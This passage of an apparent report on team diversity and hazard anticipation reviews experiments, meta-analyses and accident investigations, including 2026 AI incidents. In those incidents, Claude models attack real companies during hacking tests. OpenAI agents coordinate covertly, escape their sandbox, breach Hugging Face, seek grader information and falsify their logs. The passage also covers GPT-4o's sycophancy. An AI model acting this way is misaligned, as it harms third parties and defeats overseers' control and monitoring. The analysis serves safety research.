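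These experiments suggest that a team gains more from including someone who actually holds a different view than from appointing a devil's advocate. If every member of a frontier safety team believes that current tests would expose a deceptive model, asking one of them to argue the opposite may yield a weaker case than a sceptic would make. A devil's advocate may still help in the many meetings where the alternative is no objection at all.

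How well members know each other also affects whether a team uses what they know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but groups in which two or all three members knew each other did best when each member had clues the others lacked. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other tended to pool their information. A company that assembles experts from many fields on the morning of a review may therefore get less from them than if they had worked together before. Newly mixed teams may also struggle partly for this reason, since people are less likely to know colleagues from other professions.

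### Mixed groups in the laboratory

A group's social mix does not determine whether its members disagree or know different facts. To find out whether social differences themselves affect discussion, researchers have to vary that mix deliberately.

In a study published in 2006, Samuel Sommers compared 29 mock juries discussing the trial of a Black defendant. Each jury was either all White or made up of four White people and two Black people. The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-White ones. They cited about 30 facts from the case, compared with 26, and made about four factual errors, compared with seven. Black jurors accounted for only part of the difference, because White jurors also cited more facts and made fewer errors on mixed juries.

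Sommers's jury study directly measured whether people used the evidence in front of them, which makes it more relevant to safety than most research on team performance. But the case concerned race, and the White members of mixed juries were more lenient towards the defendant even before discussion began. They may have been taking extra care to avoid prejudice. If so, the same mix might not affect a discussion of reactor cooling. Sommers also could not check whether the mixed juries reached better verdicts, because nobody knew the correct one.

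In a 2009 experiment by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale, three members of the same fraternity or sorority began discussing a murder mystery, and a fourth student joined them a few minutes later. Groups found the culprit 60% of the time when the newcomer came from a different fraternity or sorority, and 29% of the time when the newcomer came from their own. With an outsider present, the original members seem to have examined the evidence more carefully, partly because they felt uncomfortable agreeing with an outsider against their friends. The improvement did not come from new ideas contributed by the outsiders.

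The groups with an outsider were also less confident in their answers and thought they had worked together less effectively. If that is common, surveys of team members will underestimate the benefit of mixed teams, because their members may mistake useful friction for failure.

In a third experiment, reported in 2014 by Sheen Levine and colleagues, 180 people in Singapore and Texas traded stocks with each other for real money in markets of six. The researchers randomly assigned them to ethnically uniform or mixed markets. The traders could see who else was in their market beforehand but could not talk while trading. Prices in the mixed markets matched the stocks' true values 58% better, and the traders' errors were less correlated. Levine and colleagues think that traders in uniform markets trusted each other's judgment too much and so accepted inflated prices.

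The small number of markets limits this evidence. The six traders in each market influence each other, so 180 people provide only 30 independent results, spread over two countries and two conditions. Resisting an inflated price is also different from recognising a danger that nobody has mentioned.

In all three experiments, much of the benefit came from a change in how people behaved around someone unlike themselves. So demographic diversity could help even with failures that harm no particular group. A team member doesn't need experience of deceptive AI models to make her colleagues check their reasoning about them. However, the experimenters give different explanations for the change, and none of them followed groups long enough to find out whether it wears off as colleagues get used to each other.

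In 2014 Evan Apfelbaum, Phillips and Jennifer Richeson pointed out that researchers tend to treat uniform groups as normal and look for what is special about mixed ones. The experiments could equally reveal a fault in uniform groups, whose members assume that people like themselves have already checked. A manager who took this view would focus more on removing complacency than on finding the ideal mix.

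The wider research is less encouraging. According to a summary by Wallrich and colleagues, Suzanne Bell and colleagues analyzed 92 studies in 2011 and found no link between a team's gender or ethnic diversity and its performance in laboratory studies, and a clear negative link in workplace studies. The three experiments are therefore better read as evidence that social differences can improve scrutiny under some conditions than as typical results.

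### More information and more division

The categorization-elaboration model, which Daan van Knippenberg, Carsten De Dreu and Astrid Homan proposed in 2004, combines the theory that differences add to a team's knowledge and skills with the theory that they divide its members. Elaboration means exchanging, discussing and combining what members know, while categorization means sorting colleagues into those like oneself and those who are different. According to the model, any kind of difference can set off both processes.

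Suppose two nurses and two programmers review software for a hospital. If the programmers come to see the nurses as outsiders who don't understand software, they may stop listening, and the nurses may stop raising problems. The team then has the same knowledge as before but uses less of it. In the model, bias between the subgroups causes this loss, and people can notice a difference without becoming biased.

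This suggests that average results are weak because the gains from extra information cancel out the losses from division. In *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor tested this explanation using 218 studies. They checked whether diversity in gender, age, ethnicity, function, education and experience was linked to more division, more elaboration or both. If the two processes were cancelling out, both links should have appeared. The only significant link they found was a weak negative one between ethnic diversity and elaboration. Neither the type of team nor how long it had worked together explained the results.

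In *It's about the process, not the product* (2024), Traylor, Dinh and colleagues analysed 406 effects covering 38,304 teams. They found that demographic diversity went with more division into subgroups, but found no support for a link with information elaboration. On this evidence, demographically mixed teams have the divisions that the model predicts but not, on average, the gain in information elaboration. That doesn't contradict the experiments in which mixed groups used more information, because an average can hide a benefit that appears only in certain settings.

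Both reviews depend on how well the original studies measured these processes. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) examined 172 studies published since the model appeared. It found that researchers often cite the idea that social and informational processes interact, but do not measure the interaction in a way that fits the theory. Most studies also treat a team as static, so they cannot observe how an early quarrel affects what members share later. The null results may therefore come from poor measurement, but after two decades the model still has little support as an account of typical teams.

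In *The Double-Edged Sword of Diversity*, Christiaan Verwijs and Daniel Russo surveyed 1,118 members of 161 agile teams, which develop software in short cycles. Teams with a wider range of ages were more effective, and teams with a greater mix of genders had more personal conflict. Diversity of role and cultural background did not show the pattern the model predicts. The surveys measured effectiveness by people's opinions and did not count the faults a team missed.

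The researchers also asked about psychological safety, the shared belief that a member can raise a problem without punishment. Teams with more of it were more effective and had less conflict, however diverse they were. They had expected it to help diverse teams in particular, but it did not change the link between diversity and effectiveness. A manager could reasonably conclude that psychological safety is worth building in any team, but that it won't by itself make diversity an advantage.

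Teams with more conflict perform worse on average. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) analysed 268 samples of teams and measured this relationship as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is negative when more conflict goes with worse performance. The correlation was −0.28 for personal friction and −0.38 for struggles over status. It was also negative, at −0.09, for disagreement about the work itself, which many researchers had hoped would help.

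This result need not contradict the experiments in which disagreement helped groups solve hidden profiles, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recorded members' preferences before the group met. Yuan and colleagues combined surveys that asked members how much conflict they had experienced, and conflict can be a result of a failing project as well as a cause. The link between conflict and performance was more negative when members rated their own team's performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time.

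The average for disagreement about work also covers a wide range, from about −0.48 to 0.30 for the middle 80% of settings. The link was worse where such disagreement tended to accompany personal friction, and more favourable in studies with questions about debate and discussion rather than conflict in general. A safety team therefore has reason to seek out different opinions while trying to keep the argument from becoming personal. Written opinions may help, because people can disagree without confronting anybody.

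### The average across 615 reports

Wallrich and colleagues conducted the largest analysis of diversity and team performance, searching in 13 languages and combining 2,638 results from 615 reports. They calculated the average correlation with performance for each kind of diversity. The highest figure here is 0.058, for research and development teams. Squaring it shows that diversity explains about a third of 1% of the variation in those teams' performance.

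| Kind of diversity or team | Average correlation | Chance that a team above the median in diversity also beats the median in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| All kinds, in research and development teams | 0.058 | 51.8% |

The last column assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, and 50% would mean no relationship. A common rule of thumb adds half the correlation to 50%, which gives 53% for research and development teams. The more diverse of two such teams would do better slightly more than half the time.

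Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance to call any correlation below 0.1 insubstantial, though they acknowledged that this threshold is subjective. All the average correlations were well below it. But the correlations varied widely, and they estimated that 80% of the underlying ones lie between −0.17 and 0.22. By the same conversion, a more diverse team's chance of doing better than the median would range from about 45% to 57%, depending on the setting.

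Most of the results on cognitive diversity concerned differences in members' education level or degrees, and there was much less evidence on intelligence or personality. The average of 0.020 is therefore little evidence of whether a team benefits from people who solve problems in different ways.

Within the broad categories, teams performed better when their members varied more in degree, job function, nationality, gender and length of service. Diversity in age, ethnicity, level of education or values was not significantly related to performance. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that people with different degrees, functions and nationalities bring different knowledge, while age, ethnicity and values mainly mark social groups. They admit that gender and length of service don't fit this explanation well. They also proposed it after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis that needs testing.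 Only 9% of the demographic results concerned ethnicity, compared with 38% for gender and 35% for age.

These findings conflict with the survey by Verwijs and Russo, where a mix of ages went with better results and a mix of genders with more friction. Such conflicts are unsurprising when the effects are so small. The average study in Reinert and colleagues' review had 85 teams, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.3 or larger. The same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.058 would require about 2,300 teams. Many of the clear benefits or harms of diversity reported in individual studies are probably due to chance or to something peculiar to the study's setting.

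The link was stronger than usual in research and development teams, and also where researchers measured creativity or innovation (an average correlation of 0.056). The extra benefit came mostly from job-related diversity in research and development, and from job-related and cognitive diversity in creative work, but not from demographic diversity. The link with job-related and cognitive diversity was also stronger for more complex tasks. A frontier safety team's work is complex and requires imagination, so these results are more relevant to it than the overall average, though the correlations are still small.

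Diversity also had a more positive relationship with performance in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. Wallrich and colleagues think teams in those countries may share authority more widely, which gives members room to express different views. They wanted to test this directly, along with the effect of psychological safety, but too few of the original reports described how the teams worked.

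Publication bias may have made demographic diversity look better than it is. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that significant negative results were much less likely to appear in journals than significant positive ones, with only 32% of the expected number published. The estimate is uncertain, with a range from 13% to 73%, and a second method gave 38%, with a range reaching almost 100%. They expect the bias to have a limited effect on the average, since most results were not significant. But the average is only 0.014, so even a small correction could remove it. The average was also no longer statistically significant when they left out 23 papers with apparent reporting errors.

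People's opinions of diverse teams can differ from the teams' results. When researchers measured performance objectively, its correlations with demographic, cognitive and job-related diversity were nearly the same, at 0.020 to 0.025. When people rated performance, job-related diversity looked better and demographic diversity looked worse. Raters may be judging partly by their beliefs about diversity. This fits the finding that fraternity members felt less effective when an outsider joined them but solved more mysteries.

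Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so good performance may have led to diversity, as may also be true of the GitHub projects. Wallrich and colleagues excluded most student samples, which ruled out many laboratory experiments. The few experiments they included were fairly artificial, although their results did not differ significantly from those of the other studies.

### Why the average says little about missed hazards

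Almost none of these outcomes measure whether a team overlooked a danger. Nearly half of the results collected by Wallrich and colleagues came from management teams, and studies of top managers commonly measure the company's financial performance. Other studies used sales, creative output, sporting results or a supervisor's rating. In Reinert and colleagues' review, 60% of the effectiveness measures came from surveys and only 15% from objective task results.

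A mix that greatly improved foresight could easily leave such measures almost unchanged, because serious hazards are rare. Suppose that 2% of projects contain one, and that uniform teams miss 40% of these hazards while mixed teams miss 20%. Among 1,000 projects of each type, the uniform teams would have eight accidents and the mixed teams four. Even if researchers measured only whether each project had an accident, the correlation between a mixed team and a safe project would be about 0.026. Wallrich and colleagues' average correlation with performance across all kinds of diversity is 0.024. The effect of a mix that halved accidents would therefore count as insubstantial by their standard.

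The two figures are similar by coincidence, so their similarity doesn't suggest that diversity halves accidents. A tiny correlation is compatible with a benefit a safety manager would welcome, but the average is just as compatible with no benefit or with harm.

People who foresee a hazard can score worse on ordinary performance measures, because a supervisor sees the launch delayed to fix it but not the accident that would otherwise have happened.

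## What accident and incident investigations say about who was on the team

Accident investigators start from a hazard that turned out to be real. They can read emails and minutes from before the accident, interview the people who wrote them, and often establish whether anyone anticipated the failure. Researchers who compare hundreds of ordinary teams can't do this, because they rarely know which dangers those teams overlooked.

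Investigators sometimes find that nobody raised the problem. In those cases the team failed to anticipate it, and a member with different knowledge might have noticed it. In other cases somebody did raise the problem, but the warning never reached anyone who could act, or the people in charge heard it and went ahead anyway. The failure then lay in how colleagues treated the warning, though a different mix of people might still have helped, perhaps by giving a lone objector an ally.

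Many real cases are mixtures, because a problem that one department knows about may be news to the next.

### When nobody raised the problem

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test gave Claude a fictional company to attack and hidden information to retrieve. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment. When Claude could not reach its fictional target, it sometimes attacked a real company instead. In another test, one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

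Neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic found it by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, so the problem had existed for about six months before anyone raised it.

Anthropic's staff had foreseen several related dangers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team decided in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The team was worried about well-resourced attackers and the growing number of AI agents working inside the company. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic wrote that this work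 missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

The staff who test Claude's behaviour had already published milder examples of the two faults that Anthropic later blamed for the incidents: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. But they had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

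One group knew how Claude might behave and another knew why open connections were dangerous, but it seems nobody applied both pieces of knowledge to a partner's tests. Someone who is hired to break into companies' systems might have asked why Anthropic's instructions to Claude set no limits on targets, because in that trade the two sides normally agree on a written list of permitted targets first. But Irregular works in security, and its staff presumably know the custom, so having the expertise was evidently not enough. Anthropic's remedy relies more on procedure than on people. It has asked its partners to check before every evaluation that the environment has no unintended connection, and to state in every prompt what is off limits.

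The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in trouble, gave little warning of the financial crisis that began in 2007. In this case, investigators did blame the kind of people on the staff. Lamdany and Wagner (2011), in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, reviewed the organisation's work from 2004 to 2007 for its Independent Evaluation Office. They expected the staff to have spotted the risks behind the crisis, but not to have predicted its date or size. The IMF gave few clear warnings even of those risks, and it largely endorsed the financial practices of the United States and the United Kingdom.

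The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office attributed much of the IMF's failure to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis to groupthink, the tendency of similar, close-knit people to leave their shared assumptions unquestioned. It described the staff as "a cohesive group of macroeconomists" who believed that markets would discipline banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis. Their standard model of the economy treated money and asset markets only in the crudest way. Many of them undervalued their colleagues who specialised in finance, and the teams that visited the largest financial centres did not always include the most experienced specialists. The Office thought the staff had ignored or misread much of the available evidence, such as the rapid growth of credit.

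But some people at the IMF saw danger. One of its twice-yearly publications described some of the risks, though in general terms and alongside a reassuring outlook. Almost half the survey respondents in departments that deal with individual countries said they seldom or never used this publication. In 2005 the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned publicly that financial innovation might have made the world riskier, but his warning had little effect on the IMF's official message. Several senior staff told the evaluators that strong dissent could "ruin one's career".

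In a formal reply, staff at the IMF (2011) agreed that the organisation should hire more financial experts and a more diverse staff, but argued that this advice "does not follow from the pre-crisis experience". Most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis. The people the evaluators credited with foresight were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities.

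The staff had their own record to defend, but they identified a real gap in the argument. The evaluators had shown that a uniform group missed the crisis, but had not shown that a mixed one would have caught it. The point about the successful forecasters is weaker. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 macroeconomists and 5 of 1,000 other experts foresaw the crisis. Two-thirds of the successful forecasters would be macroeconomists, even though the other experts were five times as likely to be right. Rajan's background supports both sides. He has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he was a professor of finance, the subject the evaluators thought the IMF had neglected.

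### When the warning did not reach the right people

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and emailed a report and video clips around NASA and its contractors. According to Spaceflight Now, NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and the official investigators counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. NASA never got the pictures, and a senior manager cancelled one request after failing to find anyone with a formal requirement for them.

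A later NASA case study (2011) described the team that assessed the foam strike on Columbia as "the right group of engineers working the problem at the right time". But managers had not made it a Tiger Team, an emergency group with defined responsibilities, so nobody in the shuttle programme led it, and its only guidance was a deadline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

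The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did find one gap in expertise. To estimate the damage, the engineers used a program called Crater, which its developers had calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and did not consult the more experienced analysts at another Boeing office, who might have explained how little the program could reveal about such a large piece. Still, adding people with a duty to object might not have helped. The Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) describes safety staff who "frequently accepted critical risks" without any analysis to support the decision.

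At OpenAI, too, staff noticed trouble in time to act. In July 2026 the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all install software from a shared server. They began leaving messages for one another on it, and later used it to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up what followed as several missed warnings. OpenAI set out the sequence in its technical report:

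| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The message board stayed in use |
| 27 June | Responders traced a suspicious network scan to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of the shared server | They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
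| 8–13 July | – | Agents built a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the break-in the next day |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

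OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. It had designed the test environment to prevent uncontrolled network traffic, and it already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

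OpenAI describes the people involved only as an internal team, responders and on-call staff, so outsiders cannot tell what a different mix of people would have changed. Those who responded in early July seem to have treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. A researcher who studies how AI systems come to pursue unintended goals might have been more alarmed that agents were cooperating without permission. If so, OpenAI might have gained more from a mixed incident-response team than from a mixed team to list threats. Its remedies include clearer rules on which teams must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

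The form of the attack surprised specialists as well. Ajeya Cotra, who studies how AI could escape human control, helped investigate it for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that work on AI risk. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had badly misjudged when she began, even though OpenAI had disclosed the break-in about a week earlier. She expected a handful of agents and found about 1,200, of which 700 had worked together to attack Hugging Face. She assumed they were looking for the answers to their tasks, but most were looking for information about the program that would score them. She also found that they had tried to falsify the records of their own actions.

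### When managers heard the warning and went ahead

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that the kind of earthquake government seismologists considered possible could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres onto the site. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method and did not build higher defences in the meantime. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a regulator's panel about evidence of a huge tsunami on the same coast in the year 869. TEPCO gave the regulator its 15.7-metre estimate four days before the disaster.

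The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* presents the findings of an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament. Its main conclusion, which beSpacific's blog post *Report* reprints, was that the accident was "manmade". The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and traced the root causes to how these organisations worked rather than to any individual's competence.

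In the English edition, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further and blamed Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience" and "groupism". This amounts to an argument about team composition, since nearly everyone in charge shared a culture. But the seismologists, the geologist and TEPCO's engineers, who supplied the warnings, were Japanese too. So were the managers of the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake and shut down safely. Its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above sea level. A colleague said that Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer from the region who knew about the tsunami of 869, had insisted on that height.

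Hirai's story fits the coverage argument, because his local knowledge led him to foresee a danger that others discounted. But by 2009 TEPCO also had good reason to take the 869 tsunami seriously. Onagawa's owner was persuaded to spend money on protection against a tsunami, while TEPCO put off the decision.

OpenAI faced a similar choice, with much less at stake, in April 2025, when it was about to update GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

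OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. Staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for some time, but no launch evaluation tracked it, and the instructions for hands-on testing did not mention it. Some expert testers still reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the standard evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

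The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. A psychiatric nurse among them might have identified the specific problem, for instance that the model was agreeing with people in distress. Managers can dismiss a vague unease more easily than a specific danger. OpenAI also wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had not been a primary focus, and to that extent the company failed to anticipate the harm.

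But OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance and had not yet made their work part of the launch process. It would also have had to weigh a nurse's objection against the same encouraging user data. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on testers' judgment even when user tests look good.

### Why investigations cannot settle the question

Investigators study teams that failed and seldom compare them with similar teams that didn't. Suppose 80% of the teams in an industry are uniform and team composition doesn't affect safety. An investigator who examined ten disasters would expect to find uniform teams behind about eight of them, and might conclude that uniformity was to blame. When a mixed team prevents an accident by spotting a fault at the design stage, no investigator writes about it. Onagawa is unusual because a disaster nearby drew attention to a good decision.

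The choice of cases also affects how often investigators find that somebody had given a warning. In a large organisation, someone has probably worried about almost everything, and the longer investigators search the files, the more likely they are to find that person. This could make failures of anticipation look rarer than they are. But a warning given only in conversation may leave no record, and investigators may then wrongly conclude that nobody noticed the problem.

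Investigators also tend to overlook false alarms. Suppose that OpenAI's testers feel uneasy about 35 of every 100 updates, including all 5 that have a serious fault. Only one in seven of their warnings would be right, so a manager who overruled them would usually be correct. OpenAI has not published such figures, so nobody outside the company can judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved. The IMF's staff made a related objection to the evaluators' advice to emphasise risks more often, fearing that economists would start listing risks as a formality and that governments would stop listening.

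Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence that came before it, an effect called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, but gave each a different ending. People rated the ending they had heard as more likely to have followed from the facts, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

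Professional reviewers are prone to a similar bias. In 1991 the anaesthetist Richard Caplan and two colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which patients had been harmed. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. An investigator who knows that seven astronauts died will probably judge the engineers' requests for pictures as clearer, and the managers' refusal as less reasonable, than they seemed that January.

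Early accounts of who knew what can also be wrong. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI's agents had been cooperating "unnoticed by humans". Later that month OpenAI disclosed that a team had noticed in May. In July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. A classification of these incidents made in early August would therefore have differed from one made in October.

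### Studies that compare teams

A few researchers have compared outcomes closely related to safety across organisations with different mixes of people. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 medical product recalls by 92 listed companies between 2002 and 2013. For the most dangerous defects, companies with women on the board announced a recall 28 days (35%) sooner after learning of the problem than companies with all-male boards, which implies a delay of about 52 days rather than 80. Companies with female directors also issued 120% more recalls for minor defects, where the decision is largely up to the company.

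A month's delay in recalling a faulty heart device could lead to deaths, so the 28-day difference would matter if having women on the board caused it. But companies choose their directors, and one that appoints women may already be more cautious or under closer public scrutiny. Wowak and colleagues could adjust only for differences they had measured, such as company size. Directors also probably leave most individual recalls to managers, so any influence would be indirect. The researchers counted the days from when the company learned of the defect, so the difference is in how quickly companies acted on a known problem, and it doesn't show that women on boards notice defects that men miss.

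Julie Hallet and colleagues (2024), in *Association between anaesthesia–surgery team sex diversity and major morbidity*, analysed 709,899 planned operations at 88 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, between 2009 and 2019. They compared hospitals where women made up more than 35% of the surgeons and anaesthetists with the rest. Across all the hospitals, 14.4% of patients had a major complication within 90 days. The odds of a complication were 3% lower (margin of error 1% to 5%) in the hospitals with more women. If the rate in the other hospitals is about 14.4%, the rate in these is about 14.0%, or four fewer patients with complications in every 1,000.

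Four patients in 1,000 would be a worthwhile gain across a health system, but the cause is uncertain. Hospitals with more women may also be newer, better staffed or more likely to be teaching hospitals, and the researchers could adjust for only some of these differences. They also measured the mix across each hospital rather than in each operating team, so an all-male team at a mixed hospital counted as mixed. The link was stronger for patients whose surgeon or anaesthetist was a woman, perhaps because women work better in hospitals with more female colleagues, or because the patients they treat there differ in some way. Nobody recorded who spoke up during an operation, or whether a mixed team caught a mistake that another would have missed.

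### More reported errors can mean a better team

Researchers could count errors instead of complications, but the count depends on people's willingness to report them. Amy Edmondson found this in a study of medication errors in eight hospital units, published in 1996. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. She attributed this to their members feeling safer admitting and discussing mistakes. A research assistant who did not know the units' scores interviewed and observed the staff, and found that the units differed greatly in how openly people talked about errors.

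With only eight units, Edmondson could not measure the effect precisely or rule out that some of the better-led units really did make more errors. But counts of reported errors can be misleading. If one unit makes 10 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 16 and reports 25%, the first reports eight and the second reports four. A manager who trusted the reports would think the second unit was twice as safe, even though it made more errors.

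Judging a mixed team by the number of problems it records runs into the same difficulty. The number may fall while the danger grows if new members feel unwelcome and keep quiet, or rise while the work becomes safer if they encourage colleagues to speak up. The extra recalls that Wowak and colleagues found at companies with female directors could therefore mean that these companies made worse products or were more willing to admit minor faults.

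AI companies' incident reports are just as hard to compare. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because it searched for them, and it later scanned about 481 million transcripts. A company that had the same incidents but didn't search for them would have reported none.

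## Which AI failures different expert groups have predicted

Knowing the outcome of an accident can distort investigators' judgment of what people expected beforehand, a problem that predictions written before the accident avoid. Forecasters, AI specialists, company leaders and two research communities that worry about different harms have all published predictions about AI. But most concern how fast AI will improve or how likely it is to cause a disaster, and few name a particular failure that a safety team could look for.

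### Specialists and generalists on the chance of disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online with people of their own type. The organisers then paired each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for a second debate, and everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who argued persuasively and accurately predicted what other participants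 would say.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, at 20%, and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

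In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed, because a forecast about the distant future carries little risk of embarrassment. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

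The format may also have made persuasion difficult. In comments on the announcement, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics. In the earlier murder-mystery experiment, strangers were worse than acquaintances at pooling clues that only one member held.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds, but again neither side moved much.

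It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the specialists' training. About 42% of the specialists in the tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Studying AI may make people worry about it, but people who already worry may also be more likely to study it or to volunteer for a tournament about extinction. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed were probably unusual in other ways.

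The exact percentages may also depend on how the question was worded. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and about 1 in 15 million when it used odds. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested this.

Members of a safety team don't need to agree on how likely a failure is. If a specialist thinks a model might hide an ability and a superforecaster thinks this very unlikely, the team can still test for it.

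### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. They included four about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and on all four AI did better than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chance that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

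| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

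The specialists were less surprised than the superforecasters, but they still gave each of these outcomes less than an even chance. The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

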